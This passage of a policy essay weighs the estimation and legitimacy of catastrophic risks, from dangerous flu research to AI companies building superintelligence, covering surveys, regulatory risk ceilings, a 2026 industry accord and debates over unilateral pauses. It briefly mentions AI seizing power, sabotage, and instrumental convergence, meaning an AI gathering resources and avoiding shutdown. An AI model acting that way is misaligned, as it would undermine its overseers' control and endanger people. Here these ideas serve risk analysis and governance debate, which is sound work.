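People agree no more closely about the risk of escaped viruses, even though laboratories have accident records. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk of making dangerous flu viruses more transmissible. American high-containment laboratories had recorded about two staff infections for every thousand years of laboratory work. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic at between 5% and 60%. They multiplied these figures to get a pandemic risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that one laboratory did the work. They calculated an average toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how deadly the virus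 would be.

Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets. In 2015 he replied that his laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Even Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, once in 10,000 years, puts the risk over three million times higher.

The two sides disagreed mainly about whether average laboratories were a fair guide to Fouchier's. His staff worked with sealed cabinets and special protective equipment, and had vaccines, antiviral drugs and a plan for isolating anyone exposed. He lowered his estimate of the risk for each protection and multiplied the reductions together. It is reasonable to give a better laboratory credit for its equipment, but multiplying the reductions assumes that the protections fail independently, and one mistake can defeat several of them at once. In 2014 the American government's disease-control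 agency discovered that it had sent another laboratory a sample of mild bird flu contaminated with H5N1. Anyone who thought the sample was mild would have had no reason to use the protections meant for H5N1.

Fouchier's own record could not settle the matter either. Ten years without an infection does not rule out a true rate as high as 26% a year, because a laboratory with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of such a record (0.74 to the power of ten). The formula for flawed arguments is more helpful. If Fouchier's calculation had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong, and the true risk in that case was the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, the risk would be about one in ten million a year. That would be a thousandth of their figure, but over 3,000 times Fouchier's.

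In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The government then commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to study the risks and benefits. Gryphon mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones and avoided estimating the absolute chance of a pandemic, because there was too little data on how often laboratory staff make mistakes. It found that only a few kinds of experiment would add much risk. These comparisons were useful for deciding which projects needed the closest review, but they couldn't show whether any project was safe enough.

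The US government ended its pause on funding gain-of-function research in December 2017 and had a panel review projects one by one. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research until a stricter policy was ready, and gave his science office 120 days to write one. The deadline passed that September without a new policy. Neither the 2017 rules nor Trump's order set a maximum probability of a pandemic, so even with a better estimate, officials would still have had to decide how much risk to accept.

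### AI: surveys instead of calculations

Lipsitch and Fouchier agreed that a pandemic would begin with an infected worker, so they could argue about how often workers get infected. AI researchers have no comparable starting point. No AI system has caused a catastrophe, and the models most likely to cause one are more capable than those with a safe record. Researchers also disagree about which steps would lead to disaster. Some expect an AI to seize power deliberately, others expect people to misuse it, and each route requires a different calculation. The thresholds meant to signal danger have also proved ambiguous.

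Surveys therefore take the place of a model. In October 2023 the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5%. Others estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. The second possibility is included in the first and can't be more likely, so the answers evidently depended on the wording. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and they answered nearly three years before the Hugging Face attack.

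The Forecasting Research Institute found an even larger disagreement in a 2022 tournament. AI experts gave a median 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while people with excellent forecasting records gave 0.38%. The institute later had a group of people worried about AI and a group of sceptics discuss the risk for weeks. Afterwards, the worried group's median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Each group had heard the other's best arguments, so ignorance of them can't explain the gap.

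Some researchers' answers may still depend on how much they know about the subject. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI professionals, only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Those who knew least about such concepts tended to worry least. But people who study AI safety usually chose the field because they were already worried, so one can't simply trust their answers instead.

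Companies' own reports mostly avoid numbers. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources without help, and that more research was needed. Häggström finds this eerily similar to the end of the 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere. In October 2025 Anthropic called the risk that sabotage by its models would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not completely negligible". Someone could honestly use "very low" for either a one-in-a-million or a 1% risk of killing everyone, but with 8.2 billion people alive, the first means about 8,200 expected deaths and the second means 82 million.

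A company could fairly object that a precise figure would be no more meaningful than Compton's, but it could give a range instead. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers always have to work with rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. A company that releases a model has decided that the risk is acceptable, whether or not it writes down a figure.

Risks also add up across releases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in order to develop AI. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. In practice the risks are related, and a harmless release is some evidence that the next similar model will be harmless. But a company that calls each model's risk very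 low should also give its estimate of the total risk.

The formula for flawed arguments makes little difference to someone who already thinks the risk is 10%. It matters most when a company claims that the risk is tiny, because supporting that claim takes an extremely reliable argument. Someone almost certain of disaster should also become a little less certain after allowing for mistakes in their own reasoning.

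### What a trustworthy estimate would need

Kent wants institutions to agree on an acceptable limit before anyone calculates the risk, and to involve experts with no stake in the experiment. Otherwise scientists can see the result and then decide it is comfortable, as happened in the first Brookhaven review. Assessors should also state exactly what their estimate covers, because the risk from one laboratory in one year is a poor guide to the risk from a hundred laboratories over twenty years.

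Ord and colleagues recommend that one team try to estimate the risk objectively while a second tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work over several rounds. They also suggest testing the method on smaller, more common accidents. An AI company could do this by publishing a forecast of how many serious unauthorised actions its agents will take per million tasks over the next six months. If it predicted one and evaluators counted a hundred, nobody should believe its estimate for catastrophes. An accurate forecast would support that estimate less strongly than a failed one would undermine it, because a catastrophe might happen in a way that minor incidents don't.

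The people who rely on an estimate also have to understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that AI tools can now write safety documents that look coherent even if no human understands the system. They propose that whoever approves a model should have to explain the safety argument, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and say which parts they don't understand. They have designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers. An executive who cannot say which assumption, if false, would make the model dangerous has no good reason to trust the risk estimate.

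## Who may accept such a risk for everyone else?

An executive might understand every assumption behind a risk estimate, correctly judge that the benefits outweigh the risk, and still have no right to go ahead. A surgeon who is sure an operation is worth the danger still needs the patient's consent. Nobody can get consent from eight billion people, so an institution whose work endangers all of them needs some other source of permission.

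### Taking a risk and imposing one

A climber who accepts a 1% chance of dying on a mountain takes a risk, while someone who levers loose boulders off a cliff above a village imposes one. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson writes that risks are "taken, run, or imposed" rather than simply existing. If someone gambles with a life to make a fortune, it matters whose life it is. People who build dangerous AI both take a risk and impose one, since a catastrophe would kill them too. Sharing the danger is some evidence that they are sincere, but it doesn't give them authority over anyone else, just as it doesn't give a drunk driver the right to endanger other people.

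The simplest rule, that nobody may impose a risk of death on people who have not agreed to it, would let everyone block everyone else's everyday activities. Everyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that a resident will die, so any resident could forbid all the others to drive. Hansson adds that a neighbour could stop that resident from heating a house with coal, because of the fumes. An institution therefore does nothing wrong merely by going ahead when some people object.

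One could require consent only for large risks. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm would still violate someone's rights, and doubted that a theory of rights could set a limit. If stealing even a penny violates a person's rights, it is hard to see why a small chance of killing them would not. This is a serious problem for the theory, but it does little to justify imposing a 10% risk. Road crashes kill about one American in 9,000 each year, and people can agree that 10% is well above a small risk even if they can't say exactly where the limit is.

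### Doing without everyone's consent

Risk analysts usually add up the expected benefits and harms and ignore who gets which. Hansson objects that a factory can then be worth having for Sweden as a whole even though its neighbours bear the entire health risk and get little of the money. He also imagines a gas leak at a chemical plant. A repairman could stop it but would have a 90% chance of dying. Otherwise the manager must release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 people nearby a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, or ten expected deaths. Comparing expected deaths favours sending the repairman, but Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse because sending him would be unfair to him.

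When a risk falls on all of humanity, nobody can complain of being singled out for the danger, though people can still complain about who benefits. But maximising expected value loses its most practical defence, which is that it works out well over many decisions. If compulsory seat belts cut expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will survive each year. Hansson points out that a nuclear war is too large for other decisions to balance out. A person can still defend maximising expected value for a single gamble with everyone's life, but only on other grounds.

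Another approach is to ask what people would agree to if they did not know who they were going to be. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains, the economist John Harsanyi assumed that they would have an equal chance of being anyone and would choose whatever gave the highest expected well-being. The philosopher John Rawls assumed that they would know nothing about their chances and would make the worst position as good as possible. Both men were thinking about how to organise a society, but their rules can be tried on superintelligence. Harsanyi's people would do something like Bostrom's calculation and might accept an enormous risk for 1,400 more years of life. People who looked only at the worst outcome would reject even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, unless refusing could end just as badly. Hansson complains that nobody has shown how people who use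 different rules would reach agreement. Imagining an agreement adds almost nothing in this case, because the answer depends on which rule we assume people would use.

Hansson's own proposal starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people, which they may override only for a good enough reason. A fair exchange can be such a reason. For example, one person may drive and endanger a neighbour because the neighbour may drive too. Since modern life involves many kinds of risk and benefit, he also allows exchanges between different kinds. Imposing a risk on someone is acceptable if it belongs to "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage".

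Hansson's proposal is stricter than the benefit argument, because the exchange has to be good for each person and not just on average. A farmer in Malawi can't build a frontier model and impose a similar risk on Anthropic and OpenAI, so they would have to compensate her in some other way, perhaps with the cures that Amodei expects. She has no claim to those cures at present, and may not be able to afford them. Even if she were sure to get them, the exchange would benefit her only if they were worth the risk at her age and by her own values. If the gamble failed completely, nobody would be left to compensate her family. The proposal would require companies or governments to guarantee a share of the benefits before imposing the risk, but it does not rule out building superintelligence.

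The nuclear case comes closer to a bargain, at least on paper. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries gave up the right to build nuclear weapons. In return, the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and all parties agreed to share civilian nuclear technology. A large nuclear war could cause famine in countries that never had a bomb, so those countries have good reason to insist on the promise to disarm. They can fairly say that they have kept their side of the bargain better than the nuclear powers, since Britain is building a new warhead and France is adding to its stockpile.

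### Ceilings for other dangers

Public authorities have had to put numbers on acceptable risk because they license factories and power stations that some neighbours oppose. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year to a member of the public as unacceptable, whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. Below that level, the operator must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The regulator asks for little more once the risk falls below about 1 in a million a year.

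America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals in 1986. A nuclear plant should add no more than a thousandth to each of two existing risks for its neighbours, dying in an accident and dying of cancer. The accident goal works out at about 1 in 2 million a year and the cancer goal at about 1 in 500,000. These goals guide the regulator's policies and are not limits in each plant's licence. In a discussion of lifetime risks, Hansson found that proposed limits for deadly risks rarely exceed 1 in 10,000. He stresses that such figures show what people accept, not what they ought to accept.

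If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, spread evenly over ten years, the yearly risk r satisfies (1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.9, so r is about 1%. That is roughly a hundred times the British ceiling and 20,000 times the American goal for accidents. The table gives the same comparison for other estimates. Amodei gave no period for his range of 10 to 25%, and he was talking about something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation, which some people might survive. The first three rows therefore probably overstate each person's risk of death.

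| Estimate | Risk per year | Compared with 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% over ten years | 2.8% | 280 times as high |
| 10% over ten years | 1% | 100 times as high |
| 10% over fifty years | 0.2% | 21 times as high |
| AI experts in 2022: 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 4 times as high |
| Skilled forecasters in 2022: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | Half as high |

AI development would therefore exceed the British limit under most of these estimates, including those of the people running the companies, but not under the forecasters'.

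In one way the ceiling is too lenient for AI. It protects an individual who lives near a hazard, and if a factory explodes, the rest of the country can look after the survivors and change the rules. The British regulator is stricter about large accidents. It considers an accident that kills 50 people intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years, which works out to 0.01 expected deaths a year. If the same limit applied to an accident that killed all 8.2 billion people, its yearly chance could be no higher than about 1 in 820 billion. Even the forecasters' estimate is about 40 million times higher than that. The regulator never meant its guideline for human extinction, but the calculation shows that a ceiling on individual risk is barely relevant to the loss of everyone.

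In other ways, a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 may be too strict for AI. Superintelligence might save the lives of the people it endangers, which a chemical works rarely does, and patients reasonably accept operations with far higher risks. As in Bostrom's calculation, an AI that prevented most ordinary deaths could lower a person's total risk even if it carried a substantial risk of its own. Closing one AI company may also leave the danger in place, whereas closing a factory removes it. But while the poor quality of the AI estimates is a reason to distrust any comparison with a ceiling, it is hardly an argument for granting a licence. A regulator would not license a reactor if its operators could only guess at the chance of a meltdown.

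### What permission do AI companies have?

No American law requires a company to get permission before training a frontier model, so companies are free to train one, as they are with most new products. Their investors and customers have agreed only for themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. An investor who reads this can decide not to buy the shares, but everyone else bears the same risk to their lives without being offered a choice.

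The nearest thing to official approval is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train frontier models should have four layers of control:

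- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

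The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face no penalty under it, but it leaves open the possibility of making these measures law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

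Outside auditors and board committees could make the work safer. But the accord is about how companies should check their models, and its reported terms don't limit the risk companies may impose or set a procedure for deciding whether to build superintelligence at all. Trump has some authority to speak for Americans, who elected him, but they make up about 4% of the people at risk.

Other official rules are hard for the public to judge. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the White House had shown its framework for evaluating AI models to leading companies but not published it. He quotes Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who wants oversight placed in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Voters can't approve or reject a limit they have never seen, though officials may have good reasons to hide the details of tests for weapons-related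 skills.

### What the public says

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to the full text in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban would last until both scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists signatories as different as Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist.

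Unlike the first condition, which concerns the facts, the second concerns permission, so a company could not meet it by proving that its system was safe. The statement does not specify how broad the consensus must be, which public has to agree or who decides whether it has agreed. Critics mostly attack the proposal's feasibility. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that stopping unilaterally would give China an enormous advantage. That may be a good reason to seek an agreement with China first, but it is not evidence that the public has agreed to the risk.

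American polls suggest that it hasn't, although the questions differ.

| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Whether developers should wait until superintelligence is demonstrably safe and controllable | 64% said they should |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
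| Bryson Gillette, late September 2026 | Companies building "superintelligent AI" | 58% opposed |

The two 64% figures match by coincidence. The institute had already taken a side, and two of the people who cite its poll work there, but they note that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported its result. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that the second poll covered 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points, and that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans chose "too fast". The third poll covered 1,000 registered voters for a public affairs firm. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that this poll defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. In the same poll, 61% also thought humans would keep little or no control over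 such AI.

None of this amounts to a demand to end AI research. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. People who say AI is moving too fast may also be thinking of something other than catastrophe. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) includes an interview with a Minnesota truck driver who mainly fears losing his job. The questions about superintelligence are more relevant, but they included neither a probability of disaster nor a list of possible cures to weigh against it. All of these polls covered only Americans. They are weak evidence of what people would choose after thinking it over, but a company that claims public support would need at least some evidence to the contrary.

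### Asking for rules while going ahead

AI companies can reply that they have asked governments to make this decision instead. Amodei wants binding laws on the pace of development. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told Fortune (2026) that safety frameworks should come "through democratic institutions". Trump has resisted slowing down for fear that China would gain an advantage, so the companies can't expect such laws soon. They say that if they waited, less careful rivals would carry on.

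This resembles a plea of necessity. Someone without a licence may drive a dying stranger to hospital if nobody else can, but that driver goes straight there and lets a qualified driver take over as soon as one appears. AI companies do much more than an emergency would require. On the day its president signed the accord, OpenAI announced a range of products meant to make AI more independent, including a new personal assistant. The companies also help create the emergency, because each is one of the rivals the others say they can't wait for.

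In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, recorded by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger accepted that company leaders are scared of what they are building and want someone to defuse the race. He thinks they are wrong to believe that nobody can. He argued that governments could greatly slow the race by restricting the huge numbers of computer chips that frontier models need. He added that the leaders also want to make a lot of money, and that some would welcome AI replacing humanity. If he is right about the chips, the companies could do more for their own safety by campaigning for that restriction than by staying ahead.

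Critics also object to the companies helping to write the rules. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but says he consistently favours regulation that would give Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring rivals to adopt tests it already uses. Such rules may still be good ones, but a conflict of interest is a problem even when everyone is honest, because people find it hard to notice how their own interests affect their judgment. For this reason, judges do not hear cases involving companies whose shares they own, even when there is no evidence that they are corrupt.

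Karpf has a similar worry about evaluators inside the companies. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects that evaluators who do comparable work for a fifth of the pay will sooner or later apply for one, and will be reluctant to offend a future employer. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. Government inspectors also leave for better-paid jobs in the industries they inspect, so public employment would not remove this temptation. But it would give the inspectors legal powers that the company could not withdraw.

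Governments also have conflicts of interest. A president who sees AI dominance as part of his legacy, or a defence ministry that wants the technology for weapons, gains by going ahead. Moving the decision from a company to a government helps only if those who don't share that interest, such as courts, opposition parties and voters, can overrule the government.

### What would count as authorisation

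In July 2016 the House of Commons voted by 472 to 117 to replace the submarines that carry Britain's nuclear missiles. Opponents had representatives who argued against the plan, the vote could have gone the other way, and a later parliament could reverse it. No AI company has permission of this kind to build superintelligence. But the vote gave permission only on behalf of the British public, and people elsewhere who might starve after a nuclear war had no say.

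A legitimate decision to impose a catastrophic risk on everyone would need much wider representation. The people deciding would have to be free to refuse and should not profit from agreeing. They would need independent estimates of the risk, a limit set in advance, as Kent recommends, and the power to withdraw permission if the estimated risk rose. On Hansson's view, they should secure a share of the benefits for the people who bear the risk. Not everyone would have to agree, just as not everyone has to agree to a new road. Future generations could not take part, so somebody would have to represent their interests.

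Countries already have some shared say over one such risk, the storage of live smallpox virus. After vaccination wiped out the disease, the remaining known stocks ended up in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. The World Health Assembly, in which almost every country has a vote, has repeatedly debated destroying them but has put it off to allow essential research. A World Health Organization committee reviews proposed experiments with the live virus, and the organization's inspectors visit both laboratories. The arrangement is imperfect because nobody could force either country to destroy its stock, but both governments have to justify keeping the virus to representatives of the other countries it endangers.

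A similar body for superintelligence would need both the United States and China as members, because a vote would mean little if either ignored it. Creating one could take years. In the meantime, a company could ask its own government for a licensing law and agree to obey a refusal even before the law passed. The government would represent only some of the people at risk, but someone outside the company could refuse the risk.

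## Can the three arguments be used together?

A company that agreed to obey a government's refusal would have to stop even if its rivals carried on, but the replacement argument gives it a reason to continue. Conflicts like this are easy to miss because institutions usually offer the three arguments together, as Amodei did in a single sentence, and three reasons sound stronger than one. Freud told a joke about a man accused of returning a borrowed kettle with a hole in it. The man replies that he returned it undamaged, that it already had a hole when he borrowed it, and that he never borrowed it. Any one of these answers would clear him, but they can't all be true. The arguments for proceeding are more compatible than the man's answers, but each pair is compatible only under certain conditions.

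### Replacement and the promise to stop

An institution may argue that if it stopped, a more reckless one would do the same work just as soon. If that were always true, stopping would make the world more dangerous even when the institution had found something alarming in its own system, so by its own reasoning it should never keep a promise to stop. An institution that sincerely makes such a promise must therefore expect that stopping would sometimes help, and in those cases it cannot justify continuing by saying that someone else would do the work anyway.

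Easy precautions don't raise this problem, since a company can add a filter to its model without giving up its place to a competitor. But they may not be enough. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, says that safe development depends on progress in safety methods, the ability to judge risk, and the ability to hold capabilities back when safety requires it. An institution that thinks nobody can hold back in a race can rely only on the first two.

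A promise to stop can still make sense if the institution adds to its rivals' work instead of replacing it. Suppose a rival is certain to build, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a careful company's influence lowers that to 14% for as long as the company also builds. If the company's own system carries an independent 5% risk, the total is about 18%, so taking part lowers the overall risk. If tests then show that its own risk is really 15%, the total is about 27%, and the company should leave even though the rival won't. The company breaks even when its own system's risk is about 7%. It could publish a limit like that and keep to it without contradicting itself.

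A company might also stop as a signal to governments. For this to work, ministers would have to notice, believe that the company was not hiding a failed product, have power over its rivals, and act before those rivals caught up. Suppose the total risk is 15% while the company takes part and 20% if it leaves for good, but only 5% if its departure leads governments to restrain everyone. Leaving then lowers the expected risk only if the chance that governments respond is above one in three. The company could lower that threshold by planning to return. If a three-month pause that failed to move governments raised the risk only to 16%, any chance above one in eleven would be enough.

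*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a unilateral pause in which a company would halt its capability research on terms that suit its own teams, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume if nobody followed. The paper replies to *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), which criticised the idea that companies should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" with no plan for what happens if the race continues. Anthropic's experience is discouraging, since it dropped its pledge to pause partly because governments had not responded to its thresholds. But no leading company has yet tried a long pause to persuade a government, so nobody knows how a government would respond.

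If a global pause proves impossible, Alexander wants careful companies to pause together for as long as their lead over careless ones allows. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research, using AI that is almost superintelligent, and release their system just before the others caught up. This requires a lead, a reliable measure of it, and research that works within weeks. If each month of research removed a twentieth of the remaining risk, a six-month lead would lower a 20% risk to about 15%, and a two-month lead would lower it to about 18%. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic is following much the same plan but will probably have less than a month for this research. At that rate, the risk would stay above 19%, so if racing for the lead had added one percentage point of risk, the research would not make up for it.

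Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to accelerating because "we are the good guys". He has a point, because the promise covers only the last few weeks and companies race until then. Governments may also not want companies to use up a lead this way. Anthropic itself has urged democracies not to squander their advantage over China.

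The last option is to stop only if others do. This doesn't contradict the replacement argument, since nobody would be left to take over the work. It requires a shared definition of stopping, a way to check compliance and, for companies, permission under antitrust law. Irving doubts that companies would find it easier than an ordinary pause, because managers would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies seldom do. Also, if a single rival refused, everyone else would be free to continue.

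An institution that relies on this promise ought to work hard to meet its condition. Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether being able to build superintelligence more safely than others justifies building it, but he is confident that anyone who builds it for that reason has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances. If competition is a company's only reason for doing dangerous work, the company should welcome a law that stops everyone. A company that lobbied against such a law would probably have other reasons for continuing.

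### Replacement and benefits

If others would build the technology anyway, they would also deliver most of its benefits. Suppose a project would find cures that save 10 million lives a year, 20 years sooner than ordinary medicine would. It would save 200 million lives. But if a rival six months behind would find the same cures, the project would save only 5 million. Suppose also that each project has a 1% chance of killing everyone, which is 82 million expected deaths.

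| What one counts | Lives saved | Expected deaths | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the project does | 200 million | 82 million | Yes |
| Only what it changes, if the rival carries on | 5 million | 81 million | No |
| Only what it changes, if the rival gives up | 5 million | None | Yes |

An institution cheats if it takes credit for the 200 million lives saved in the top row and also claims the absence of added deaths in the bottom row. It may leave out risks that rivals would have created anyway, but then it must also leave out the benefits those rivals would have brought. In this example, saving 5 million lives can justify an added risk of at most about 1 in 1,600, while saving 200 million would seem to justify 1 in 41. An institution with no rival for 20 years could claim all the benefits, but it would also be responsible for all the risk.

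Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes this mistake easy but doesn't require it. The company may use a *marginal risk analysis*, which means arguing that its own systems matter less because other developers' systems unavoidably pose risks too. If it does so while the industry's risk is high, it must also describe its competitors, the benefits of proceeding, and its efforts to get governments to act. The policy doesn't require it to subtract the benefits that those competitors would bring. But Anthropic promises to admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, so readers can at least see both the marginal and the absolute risk.

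Some benefits do depend on who builds the technology. Amodei expects well-directed AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse, and a careless rival might not provide those defences. Keeping the most powerful AI away from an authoritarian government could also be a very large benefit. But an institution that relies on these benefits is arguing about how much worse its rival would be, and cures for disease hardly matter to that argument.

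### Benefits and strict safeguards

Someone can accept Bostrom's simplest calculation, which favours launching superintelligence at any risk below 97%, and still promise to stop at a 1% risk, because even a risk worth taking may be worth reducing first. With the same figures for deaths as before, stopping for three months at a 1% risk makes sense if the work done in that time cuts the risk to below about 0.8%. A strict threshold should therefore mark the point where a short delay makes the work much safer, which can be far below the highest risk the benefits would justify.

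This defence assumes that the work will start again. The table shows how much safety a one-year delay must add if there is some chance that work never restarts in the lifetime of people now alive.

| Chance that work never restarts | A year's delay must cut a 10% risk to below |
|---|---|
| None | 9.3% |
| 1% | 8.4% |
| 5% | 4.5% |
| 10% | Even removing the whole risk is not enough |

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a pause is unlikely to become permanent. She compares people who fear a permanent stop to someone on fire who refuses help in case they can never get warm again. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that progress depends on a huge flow of investment that would be hard to restart, so after a pause AI would have to wait for computer chips to slowly improve. Investment could well collapse,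 but this is weak evidence that it would never return. Funding for AI fell sharply in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered both times. If work resumed after ten years, about 8% of people now alive would have died, which is a serious loss but much smaller than losing the benefits for everyone. A company that kept selling its existing models during a pause would also give investors a reason to stay.

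People who give weight to future generations can defend strict thresholds more directly, since extinction is then a far greater loss than delay. But they can't also use Bostrom's 97% to show how large the benefits are, because his calculation of that figure leaves out future generations.

### Amodei's position

In September Amodei wrote that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The "or" matters because the two losses arise mainly in different cases. If every country stopped, people would lose the benefits but no authoritarian state would get ahead. If only democracies stopped, an authoritarian state might get ahead, but many of the benefits would still arrive, perhaps later and on worse terms. One therefore can't add the two losses together, but they can still support an argument by cases that stopping is a mistake whatever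 other countries do.

The argument for proceeding is weaker if everyone stops, because a temporary pause only delays the benefits, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He may now accept this. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) reports that he thinks the United States should pause only if China does too. He called the chances "very low" but added that "we should try". A week earlier he had called a pause undesirable, which is consistent with this only if he meant a pause that China did not join.

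The argument about only democracies stopping is stronger, but it applies to the American industry as a whole. If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of China. Anthropic therefore has to justify its own participation by the race to the top and by benefits that its American rivals would not provide.

Amodei's promise to stop if AI cannot be built safely passes the test too. If nobody could build it safely, China would gain nothing by finishing first, and Anthropic could no longer claim to be the safer builder. The choice is harder if developers could make AI safe in ten years but not in two, and China is three months behind. Fear of authoritarian states then favours continuing, while fear of catastrophe favours stopping, and Amodei's promise does not settle which should prevail. Lifland thinks this is roughly the situation today.

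Anthropic could use all three arguments consistently if its participation in the race passed the counterfactual test. It would need to take credit only for the reduction in total risk and for benefits nobody else would bring. It would also need to say how dangerous its own models would have to be for it to leave the race, and to join any pause it could verify. Amodei has defended parts of this position, but he has published neither that danger threshold nor an estimate of how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals.

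### The AI Futures Project's alternative

Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project also prefer to pause now, negotiate with China, and resume slowly only if the talks fail. They describe the agreement they hope for, Plan A, in the scenario *AI 2040*. In it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, developers make all their AI research public so that governments can check what others are doing, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's writers, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says the group prefers Plan A to a complete and permanent pause, partly because researchers could keep learning how to align and control AI.

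The plan is consistent with the replacement argument, because the pause ends if a determined rival would otherwise win. The AI Futures Project agrees that choosing the lesser evil is generally right, but refuses to recommend a race that it thinks could easily end in extinction or dictatorship. The plan can also pass Bostrom's kind of test. If we count only people alive today, a ten-year delay is worthwhile when it cuts a 10% risk to below about 2.5%, or a 25% risk to below about 19%. The delay might also do less harm than this suggests, since less powerful AI would still bring benefits. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's writers, describe economic growth as "roughly doubling every year" even during the slowdown.

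The plan's main weakness is time. If American companies paused in January 2027 and China kept its present pace, China would catch up in about three months, but the deal in the scenario does not come until 2029. As with a domestic slowdown, the pause could last that long only if China slowed too, perhaps under an interim halt or because the United States held it back. Lifland's fallback plan includes measures to hold China back, but threats made during the talks might make an agreement harder to reach.

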